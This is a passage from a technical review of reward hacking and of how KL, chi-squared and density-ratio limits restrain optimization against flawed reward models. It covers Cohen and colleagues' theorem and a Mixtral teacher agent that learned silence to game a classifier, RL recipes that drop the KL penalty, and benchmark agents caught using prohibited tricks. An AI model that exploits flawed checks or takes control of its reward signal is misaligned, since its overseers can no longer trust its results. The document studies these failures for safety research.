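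3. An event E occurs that has never occurred before.

For any value v below the best attainable, the theorem says that some policy achieves more than v after E, with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits.

One bit is 0.69 nats. K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the utility function, and ξ is the probability the predictor gave the history so far. The program uses the product v · ξ to determine when its search has found a good enough plan, and d is a constant for the code that runs the search. The limit covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime.

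The proof constructs the cheap policy from the predictor's own uncertainty.

1. Take any model in the mixture and write a twin that predicts the same behaviour until E occurs, then follows the high-reward plan. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
2. Before E occurs, a model and its twin make identical predictions. No amount of data can change their relative weight.
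3. When E occurs, the twins therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The predictor gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the plan gives it, so the plan's divergence is at most Δ bits.

More training data hardly helps. Its only effect is to raise the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

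The theorem shows that some policy within the KL limit earns high reward, so a capable enough optimizer could earn at least as much. Whether this is dangerous depends on the separate premise that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results.

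They describe d as small but don't estimate Δ. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, far above the 10 nats of best-of-60,000. But over a million actions, that would average 0.0007 nats per action. The result is therefore more worrying for a long-running agent under a per-step penalty than for a chatbot with a tight limit on each answer.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher, and Mixtral served as its base policy and also wrote the student's replies. A classifier rated how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each transcript was 256 tokens long.

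The researchers had trouble tuning the usual per-token penalty. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole transcript. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others.

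With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because after a few empty turns Mixtral also predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which added little KL divergence and fitted more replies into the transcript. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could not make the silence permanent, but it used almost the whole budget moving towards it.

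GPT-3.5 Turbo judged pairs of transcripts. It preferred unmodified Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82.3% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the transcripts without raising the total KL budget, which lowered the KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should watch total KL instead of KL per token.

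They also suspect that Mixtral considers silence more likely than it is in the training data. A policy that always behaves in a certain way has a KL divergence from the base model of at least ln(1/P), where P is the base model's probability of that behaviour, so a 10-nat budget allows this only if P is at least 1 in 22,026. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This is a guess, since they did not measure the data and the 10-nat agents were not always silent.

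The experiment shows that a simple behaviour, once started, can continue while adding little KL divergence. It doesn't show that high-reward plans are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. The result may just reflect language models' tendency to continue any repeated pattern, in familiar situations as well as unfamiliar ones.

### Avoiding what a trusted person might not do

The proposed remedy is a more cautious base policy. Suppose three models of the trusted person are equally plausible, and they assign probabilities of 98%, 99% and 100% to replying, and 2%, 1% and 0% to deleting the files. A Bayesian predictor averages them and gives deletion a probability of 1%, so a policy that always deletes has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the predictor.

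A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. Here, it replies 98% of the time, never deletes the files, and asks a person for help the remaining 2% of the time. With this imitator as the base policy, any policy that might delete the files has an infinite KL divergence from it.

If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person. Designers can make it as likely as they want that the true model is included by keeping more models, but the imitator will then ask for help more often. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

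An earlier result is that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is finite, so requests eventually become rare. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator for a realistic system. A group of separately trained models might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

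Even if the base model imitated a person exactly, a KL limit would fully exclude only what that person never does. A policy within the limit could still make the person's rare mistakes much more common.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

Another remedy keeps the ordinary base policy but changes the measure of distance. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) first defines reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This is a stricter condition than overoptimization, since a policy can be well past the peak in true reward and still beat the base policy.

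One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a plausible proxy for short commutes because higher speeds usually go with shorter commutes. But an automated car can raise the average by stopping on the on-ramp forever, which keeps the highway clear and traps everyone behind it.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average density ratio over what the new policy does, minus 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

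true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where gains are relative to the base policy and σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. For the proof, rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward then has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting this largest possible shift from the proxy gain leaves the guaranteed part.

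In the ten-summary example, r is 0.66 and the base policy's average true reward is 1.51. The values in the guaranteed column hold for any true reward that has the same mean, spread and correlation with the proxy.

| | KL, in nats | Chi-squared | Largest density ratio | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 1.29 | 2.66 | 4 | 1.82 | 2.78 |
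| Best-of-4 | 0.62 | 1.27 | 3.9 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| KL-regularized, β = 1 | 0.76 | 3.03 | 14.3 | 1.54 | 1.68 |
| Maximizer | 4.61 | 99 | 100 | −7.09 | −5.00 |

The KL-regularized policy has a smaller KL divergence from the base policy than the quantilizer does, but a larger chi-squared divergence, mainly because it makes the exploit 14 times as likely.

The theorem justifies maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ_proxy · √(1 − r²) · √χ². A policy is guaranteed to improve on the base policy if it increases the proxy reward by more than this penalty. For every r below 1, though, there are cases where better policies exist but none meets this condition.

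The designers also have to know the correlation r, which depends on rare outputs. If a sample of base-policy outputs contains no exploits, the measured r could be 1, in which case the recommended penalty would be zero.

### Comparing states instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should compare the states the two policies reach, because similar actions can lead to very different states. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks close to it at every step, but over time the lower doses move the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

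A penalty on the average divergence between action choices provably can't guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever standard divergence it uses. In one counterexample, the agent starts in a good state and can move to a bad state that it can never leave, and the proxy wrongly prefers the bad state. Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance of moving to the bad state at each step, the new policy has a 2% chance, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The policies differ by only 0.004 nats per step in the good state, but the weighted share of time spent there falls from about a half to about a third.

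Averaging is part of the problem. In this example, the action divergence is 0.001 nats averaged over steps but 0.13 nats summed over them, while the KL divergence between the states visited is about 0.06 nats. The sum is never smaller than the divergence between states, so limiting the sum also limits where the policy ends up. But it also penalizes harmless differences, such as taking a different route to the same place.

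When a language model writes a single response, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it, so the summed KL over tokens equals the KL between states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

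| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | No penalty | KL between actions | Chi-squared between states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | rewards speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | omits political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | puts cost before health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
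| Tomato watering | rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot responses | small reward model in place of a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. On insulin dosing, the state-based penalty also achieved most of the possible improvement, while the action-based penalty achieved none. Most of that difference came from comparing states, since a KL penalty on both states and actions scored −48.9. In the tomato environment, the choice of divergence mattered more, and the same KL penalty scored only 6.86.

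Comparing states wasn't always better. In the traffic simulator, chi-squared between states alone scored −2.18, worse than KL between actions. The researchers also chose each penalty strength by its true reward, which a developer normally couldn't measure.

For the chatbot, chi-squared and KL regularization had similar median win rates, but KL was less reliable. GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, and the median win rate was 52.8% with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL. All five chi-squared runs were between 52% and 54%, while one of the five KL runs fell to 11.9%. That run suggests a problem with KL, but five runs are too few to estimate how often it fails.

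Laidlaw and colleagues presented this work at ICLR 2025. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* argues that their method optimizes against one fixed proxy and lacks strong guarantees for wider classes of correlated proxies.

### What each cap rules out

A cap on the largest density ratio is the strictest of the three. If no ratio exceeds R, then the chi-squared divergence (χ²) is at most R − 1, and KL is always at most ln(1 + χ²). But a policy with a small KL can still have an enormous χ².

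To compare the caps fairly, suppose each is just loose enough to permit a 0.1-quantilizer. The limits are then a density ratio of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9, and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. The table gives the highest probability an exploit could reach under each cap.

| Exploit's base probability | Density ratio at most 10 | Chi-squared at most 9 | KL at most 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
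| 1 in 100 | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 32% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |

When an exploit is 100 times rarer in the base model, the highest probability the policy can give it falls 100-fold under the density-ratio cap, about tenfold under the chi-squared cap, and by at most half under the KL cap.

A chi-squared cap also limits many heavy-tailed errors that a KL cap doesn't, because it limits the average of any hidden harm with a finite variance. In the earlier example with a tail of 1/t³, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 10 million. Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tail result also applies to KL between the states visited, so comparing states doesn't by itself solve the problem with KL.

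Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, is a worse constraint than KL. A cap on it loose enough to allow a 0.1-quantilizer would also allow a policy that produces an exploit 90% of the time, even if the base policy never produces it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, the policy that scores highest on the flawed reward raises the probability only of actions that maximize that reward, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

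### The case for KL

KL is much easier to use than the alternatives because estimating it requires only the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled tokens. Chi-squared depends on the density ratios themselves, so a few outputs with huge ratios can dominate the estimate. To compare states, Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They also had to clip the penalty and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end to keep training stable.

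A KL penalty is also good at preserving fluency, for the same reason that it is poor at preventing a sudden change of direction. Garbled text is improbable at almost every token, so the penalty keeps growing. Fifty tokens that each have a base probability of 1 in 1,000 add up to 345 nats, compared with 4.6 for the single "Sure". If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a KL penalty is enough for true reward to keep improving, as explained earlier.

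A stricter cap also limits good behaviour. If the base policy finds the right answer to a hard problem once in a million attempts, a chi-squared cap of 9 keeps the new policy's success rate below about 0.3%, while a KL cap of 2.3 nats allows 20%. Chi-squared and density-ratio caps therefore suit tasks that the base policy already does fairly well, but prevent most of the gain on tasks where it almost always fails.

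## How close to the base model does current training stay?

Training on human preferences usually still includes a KL penalty, but since 2025 many open recipes for reasoning models have dropped it or made it very small. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and developers mostly train them on problems whose answers a program can check.

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. The standard version also subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

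### Reasons for dropping the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point anyway. This is a weak argument, since a limit that restricts this movement could still have a benefit. *UloRL* (2025) also removes the penalty, following DAPO.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a better reason for dropping the penalty. With a learned reward model, the penalty keeps the policy near outputs the reward model scores accurately. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so Liu and colleagues see no need for the penalty. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would use.

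*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics questions, drops the KL penalty because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in memory on its two GPUs. *Learning When to Think* (2026) removes the penalty to encourage exploration. It trains a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early when it can, which the base model rarely does. But exploits are also rare under the base model, and a KL penalty discourages them in the same way as useful new behaviour.

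### Reasons for keeping it

Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a small KL penalty and disputes DAPO's reasoning, arguing that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models with no earlier fine-tuning. Nvidia started from a model that already reasoned coherently. The penalty helped keep the model's answers varied, which matters because GRPO learns by comparing answers within a group and stalls when they are nearly identical. Nvidia also wanted to avoid overfitting to spurious rewards.

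Two projects with specialized uses mention exploits more directly. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses the KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for materials science, uses it to guard against degraded language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs".

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. It also describes a flaw in the usual estimate of the penalty. When a token has become much less likely than it was under the reference model, the estimate can push its probability back up with disproportionate force and destabilize training. DeepSeek corrected the estimate and kept the penalty term.

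Some penalties mainly serve purposes other than keeping a model near a trusted one. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards came only at the end of a task. These experiments trained models from scratch, so the term measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the training data. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares the trained model with its base, but uses other divergences to stop the trained model's answers from becoming too alike.

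The coefficients vary enormously.

| Recipe | Task | β | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | competition mathematics | 0 | none |
| Liu and colleagues | competition mathematics | 0 | none |
| *Aryabhata 2* | science and mathematics | 0 | none |
| *Learning When to Think* | choosing how long to reason | 0 | none |
| *Scaling Up RL* | mathematics, code, science, puzzles, instructions | 0.0001 | a snapshot, replaced from time to time |
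| *Target Policy Optimization* | models trained from scratch | 0.04 | the latest sampling policy |
| *ReviewGuard* | peer review | 0.1 | the fine-tuned starting model |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | reasoning, agent tasks and general requests | varies by subject | a reference model |

A larger KL coefficient doesn't always make training more stable. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.001 with β = 0.04. The model trained with the smaller value scored slightly higher on three of four tests. With the larger value, the model gave long, often nonsensical answers for about 200 steps.

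Another option is to set a target KL and adjust β during training to stay near it, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their 2019 experiments. Where the recent recipes in the table give a number, it is a single value of β, not a target KL. A target limits the total distance more directly, but Kwa and colleagues were most worried about exploits when training holds the KL at a fixed value.

### How much restraint does a small coefficient provide?

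Suppose an output gets a reward of 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. The optimal KL-regularized policy then multiplies the base policy's odds of passing by e^(1/β). On a prompt the model can't solve, one base-policy output in a million might pass by exploiting a flaw in the check. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy returns this exploit about 2% of the time. At β = 0.04, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, and at β = 0.0001 the penalty has essentially no effect on the optimum.

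Real training stops short of the optimum, and recipes scale their rewards differently, so these figures don't predict what any recipe in the table would do. The scaling can also weaken the penalty on hard prompts. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When half the answers pass, a passing answer scores 1. When only one of 16 passes, it scores 3.9, and that one success might be an exploit. Liu and colleagues removed the division because it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions.

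Recipes without a KL penalty still limit how fast the policy changes. In DAPO, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 28% higher than when the model generated the current batch. The usual limit is 20%, which DAPO raised so that unlikely tokens could become common sooner. Like a quantilizer, this rule limits a density ratio, but the ratio is relative to a recent policy, so the increases multiply across batches. At 28% per batch, a token with a probability of 1 in 200,000 could become nearly certain within 50 batches.

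### What happens when developers reset the reference?

Nvidia found that, with a fixed reference, the KL penalty increasingly dominated training and the updates shrank. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason. To fix this, Nvidia reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer when progress stopped or test scores fell. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way in eight successive runs, and scores started improving again after the first reset.

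Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns the measured KL divergence to zero without moving the policy back toward the base model. In the first round, the optimal policy reweights the base probabilities by exp(r/β). The second round starts from that policy and applies the same factor again. After k rounds with the same reward, the result is the same as one round with a KL coefficient of β/k.

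Here is what happens to the ten summaries from the first section when β = 2 in every round.

| Rounds | Equivalent β | KL from latest reference, in nats | KL from base policy, in nats | Exploit chosen | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 4.6% | 1.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 14% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.4 | 51% | −0.83 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 4.2 | 93% | −4.40 |

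By the eighth round, the policy almost always returns the exploit, but the divergence from the latest reference is only 0.01 nats. A developer who watched only that number would think the model had hardly changed.

The total divergence from the base policy in this example can't exceed 4.6 nats, because the exploit's base probability is 1 in 100. If rewards have no upper limit, the total can grow indefinitely. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.5, each round moves the policy 2 nats from its latest reference. Every round shifts the policy in the same direction, so its divergence from the base policy after k rounds is 2k² nats, or 200 nats after ten rounds.

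### Do repeated rounds help if the reward model is new each time?

Replacing the reward model is different from resetting the reference, because a new reward model can correct the errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh human feedback. Each round then adds

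(d/k) · (α − β · ln(d/k)),

and the k rounds together give

d · (α − β · ln d) + β · d · ln k.

The last term is the benefit of fresh reward models. With the illustrative constants from earlier (α = 0.6 and β = 0.25), the gold score peaks at 1.01 in a single round. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise it to 2.42.

The estimate assumes that both constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, as they do in the example with normal rewards. It also can't hold for very short rounds, because the formula exceeds the earlier limit of 1.41 · d for normally distributed gold rewards once each round covers less than about 0.0015 nats. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance and left finding that distance to further research. In the 2025 study of iterated training mentioned earlier, the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

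Resetting only the reference gives none of this benefit. The reward keeps the same errors, so training continues along the same curve.

### How far do models move without a penalty?

Reinforcement learning can stay fairly close to the base model even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty.

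At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the language model much less than supervised fine-tuning did, as measured by KL, and preserved more of its earlier skills. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that trained on the model's own current outputs kept it closer to the base model than the two that trained on outside answers. Also training on incorrect answers made little difference.

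Their explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights outputs the model already produces, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward very different ones. In a small image-classification task, they calculated the correct labels that required the least KL divergence from the base model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers mattered more than the algorithm.

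KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for the image classifier and 71% for the language models. This KL is averaged over the base model's outputs, while the usual penalty averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In its simulations, reinforcement learning had this advantage when the starting policy's outputs formed several separate clusters, but supervised fine-tuning could cause less forgetting when there was only one.

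These results are consistent with DAPO's claim that reasoning models move far from their starting points, because a model can move a long way and still end up closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning would have left it. Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship is untested at the scale of the largest models. Their experiments measured the loss of old skills, which is a different problem from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

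### Is pass/fail training already a quantilizer?

Among all policies whose outputs always pass a check, the one with the least KL divergence from the base policy samples from the base policy until an output passes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the closest such policy that the model can represent, even with no KL penalty. In the idealized case where the model can represent any distribution, the result is the rewind-and-repeat quantilizer from an earlier section, with q equal to the share w of base-policy outputs that pass.

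How much protection this gives depends on the prompt. Suppose one output in 10,000 is an exploit that passes. If another 20% of outputs are honest solutions, the final policy returns the exploit 0.05% of the time. If there are no honest solutions, it returns the exploit every time, and the KL divergence is 9.2 nats.

Actual training can behave worse than this ideal. One network handles every prompt, so an exploit learned on one problem may spread to others. The ideal policy would also keep the passing answers in their original proportions, but DAPO's early runs often produced groups of nearly identical answers.

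The choice of training problems can also favour exploits. DAPO discards prompts on which all 16 answers pass or all fail, because they provide no training signal. It would keep a prompt on which 15 honest attempts fail and one exploit passes. DeepSeek similarly kept only synthetic agent tasks that its model passed at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes impossible tasks but keeps those that the model can pass only by cheating, if it does so at least once.

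### Exploits in recent models

Evaluators have found recent commercial models using exploits. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents two hours and one GPU to make a language model run faster. It tested 15 agent configurations, including some that used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as swapping in a different model or sending the work to an outside service. An AI judge checked each run for these and other tricks, including returning text prepared in advance.

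The judge flagged 11 of 180 runs (6.1%). People audited 50 of the runs and found no false positives and one violation the judge had missed.

The benchmark tests finished models, so its results don't show how far each had moved from its base model or whether its developer used a KL penalty. Without KL figures for the training runs, we can't attribute the exploits to a missing penalty. The agents may have found the exploits while trying to meet the benchmark's goal, rather than learned them from a faulty training reward.

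Nvidia's report shows that training can go wrong even with a KL penalty. In the third run, answers suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated itself and failed to stop. The small KL penalty hadn't prevented this, though the behavior was probably not an exploit. Nvidia then changed the reward to penalize answers that didn't end properly.

### Did the field adopt quantilization by accident, and is it now abandoning it?

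Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model was valid, which is close to the reason for quantilizing. The earlier claim that developers adopted something like quantilization by accident is therefore only partly right.

The open recipes for reasoning models better fit the warning that developers might drop the penalty just as casually. Some developers removed it to save memory or encourage exploration, neither of which addresses the hidden costs that Taylor's quantilizer was designed to limit. But much of the restraint was already gone by then, and lowering β from 0.0001 to zero gives up little protection. Even a stronger penalty acted mainly like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

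How much this matters depends on what the reward checks. The case for less restraint is strongest in mathematics. DAPO rewrote its problems so that every answer was an integer, and its reward compares the model's answer with the correct one. A model can still reach the right integer by guessing or by bad reasoning, but unusual wording can't make a wrong integer match.

The case for dropping the penalty is weaker for code. Nvidia rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed, but a program can pass tests without solving the problem. The case is weaker still for agents that can change the system that scores them, since that kind of access made some of the prohibited tricks in INFERENCEBENCH possible. For general requests, DeepSeek uses a language model to score answers against a rubric, so the original concern about learned rewards still applies. A developer who trains on all these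 tasks together can't justify dropping the penalty everywhere just because mathematics answers are checkable.

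## Which changes to the selection rule or the reward model reduce exploitation?

Several variants of best-of-n stop true reward from collapsing as the number of samples grows, but most have another setting that can cause the same collapse if it is chosen badly. In ordinary best-of-n, n determines both how many outputs the system examines and how strongly it favours high scores. Some methods separate these two roles, so a developer can draw more samples without favouring high scores more strongly. Others change the scores themselves, because a rule that uses only the score cannot distinguish an exploit from a good answer with the same score.

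### Choosing at random among the top few

The simplest change is to draw n outputs, keep the k with the highest scores, and return one of those at random. This is a practical way to run a quantilizer with q = k/n. The expected number of copies of an output among the n draws is n times its base probability, and the rule returns each copy with a probability of at most 1/k. The probability of returning any given output is therefore at most n/k times its base probability.

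Picking at random from the top 10 of 100 samples makes any output at most ten times as likely as under the base model. This is the same limit as best-of-10, but the average score quantile is 0.946 instead of 0.909. Picking from the top 100 of 1,000 keeps the same limit and raises the average to 0.950. When the reward model is good, both rules lose some quality compared with best-of-100, which averages 0.990.

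In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) arrive at the same rule without citing Taylor. They penalize a policy only for how far its density ratios exceed a limit M. The optimal policy is then the base policy restricted to the top 1/M of scores, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

They judge methods by win rate, meaning how often a policy's output has a higher true reward than a random output from the base policy. Their error measure, ε, is how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random base-policy outputs is better. Compared with any other policy, the rule's win rate falls short by at most a constant times

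M · ε + excess + 1/n.

The excess is the average, under the base policy, of the amount by which the other policy's density ratio exceeds M. The assumption about coverage, meaning how often the base policy already produces good answers, enters through this term. If the base policy is right 5% of the time, a policy that is always right has a density ratio of 20 on every right answer. The excess is then zero at M = 20 and 0.5 at M = 10.

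Ordinary best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of M and some logarithmic factors, so it gets worse as n grows. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can improve much on the best trade-off between M · ε and the excess. For win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore close to optimal.

They describe their variant as provably free of reward hacking, meaning that drawing more samples doesn't weaken its guarantee. A badly chosen M still does harm. If the top 1% of scores all come from exploits, a quantilizer with M = 100 returns almost only exploits, however many samples it draws.

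The bound is also too loose to be useful numerically. At M = 10, it is uninformative unless the reward model misorders far fewer than one pair in ten, and even the better reward models in the earlier experiments misordered about one in five. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, ε is at least 0.25 for any proxy without ties, because the definition counts half an error for each pair that is tied under the true reward but not under the proxy.

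Win rate also counts a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one as the same loss. This is one reason best-of-n looks better on win rate than on average true reward, which a few terrible outputs can sharply lower. Taylor's bound accounts for severity and applies to the same rule, so it is the more relevant guarantee for rare, serious harm. Sriraman and Block's paper is theoretical, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers can tune n.

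### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. It is ordinary best-of-n when T is very low and picks among the n outputs at random when T is very high. As n grows, it approaches the optimal KL-regularized policy with β = T.

Soft best-of-n with raw scores therefore shares that policy's weakness. In the ten-summary example with T = 1, its chance of returning the exploit approaches 14% as n grows, compared with 100% for best-of-n and 4% for a random choice from the top quarter. As with that policy, converting the scores to quantiles first limits the density ratio to a fixed maximum for any n.

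In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested the quantile version. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model answered prompts designed to expose safety weaknesses, and a language model judged how harmless the answers were. The researchers estimated the quantiles by scoring 256 responses to each prompt. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, and a weaker one, Beaver, which also increased unsafe choices in Wachi and colleagues' tests.

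With the Beaver reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. But the plotted harmlessness scores range only from about 0.48 to 0.52 with Beaver, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 with ArmoRM. In this test, using a better reward model made far more difference than using a softer selection rule.

Their theory supports the same conclusion. The bound for best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any output, while the bound for soft best-of-n depends on a weighted average of squared errors, which is never larger. But the soft bound has an extra term, T · ln C, where C is 1 divided by the base probability of the truly best outputs. With a perfect reward model, this term makes the soft bound worse.

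Both bounds also multiply the reward model's error by √C. If the best answer has a base probability of one in a million, √C is 1,000, while rewards only range from 0 to 1. The bounds explain when smoothing might help but are of little use for choosing T.

Soft selection gave modest gains in Khattar and colleagues' robot simulations. They used 75 candidates per choice and tried four temperatures for each kind of simulator error. The table shows the temperatures they highlight.

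| Simulator error | Safe completion, best-of-75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the 90% interval for safe completion is about 3 points either way, and each pair of intervals overlaps. The researchers picked the temperatures using the same episodes, which biases the comparison toward the soft rule. No single temperature was best for every kind of error.

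Khattar and colleagues also changed the score's weights on safety and progress. With 75 candidates, this raised safe completion from 34 to 43 of 50 episodes in the group of tasks where a hand was nearby and the simulated arm responded too strongly. Across the 57 held-out tasks, the gain when the arm responded too strongly was only 1.6 points. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights increased violations and reduced safe completion.

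### Randomizing n and tuning with labels

Khalaf and colleagues propose two related tools in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and returns the highest scorer. If n is 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ, averaging the best-of-n density n · u^(n−1) over the possible values of n gives

(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u−1)).

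This is close to the exponential tilt that gives the highest average quantile for a given KL divergence, and the paper calls the remaining KL gap negligible. A developer can also adjust the strength of selection more finely than by changing n, because μ needn't be a whole number.

HedgeTune searches for the setting of such a rule that gives the highest true reward. T(u) is the true reward at score quantile u. As in the earlier quantile formula, a developer can average T(u) under the density for each setting, then choose the setting with the highest average. Estimating T requires outputs with trusted labels.

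Khalaf and colleagues report that hedged selection significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation. But tuning the hedge on labelled outputs, like the held-out cap on n described earlier, can't correct for exploits too rare to appear in those outputs.

### A chi-squared penalty at selection time

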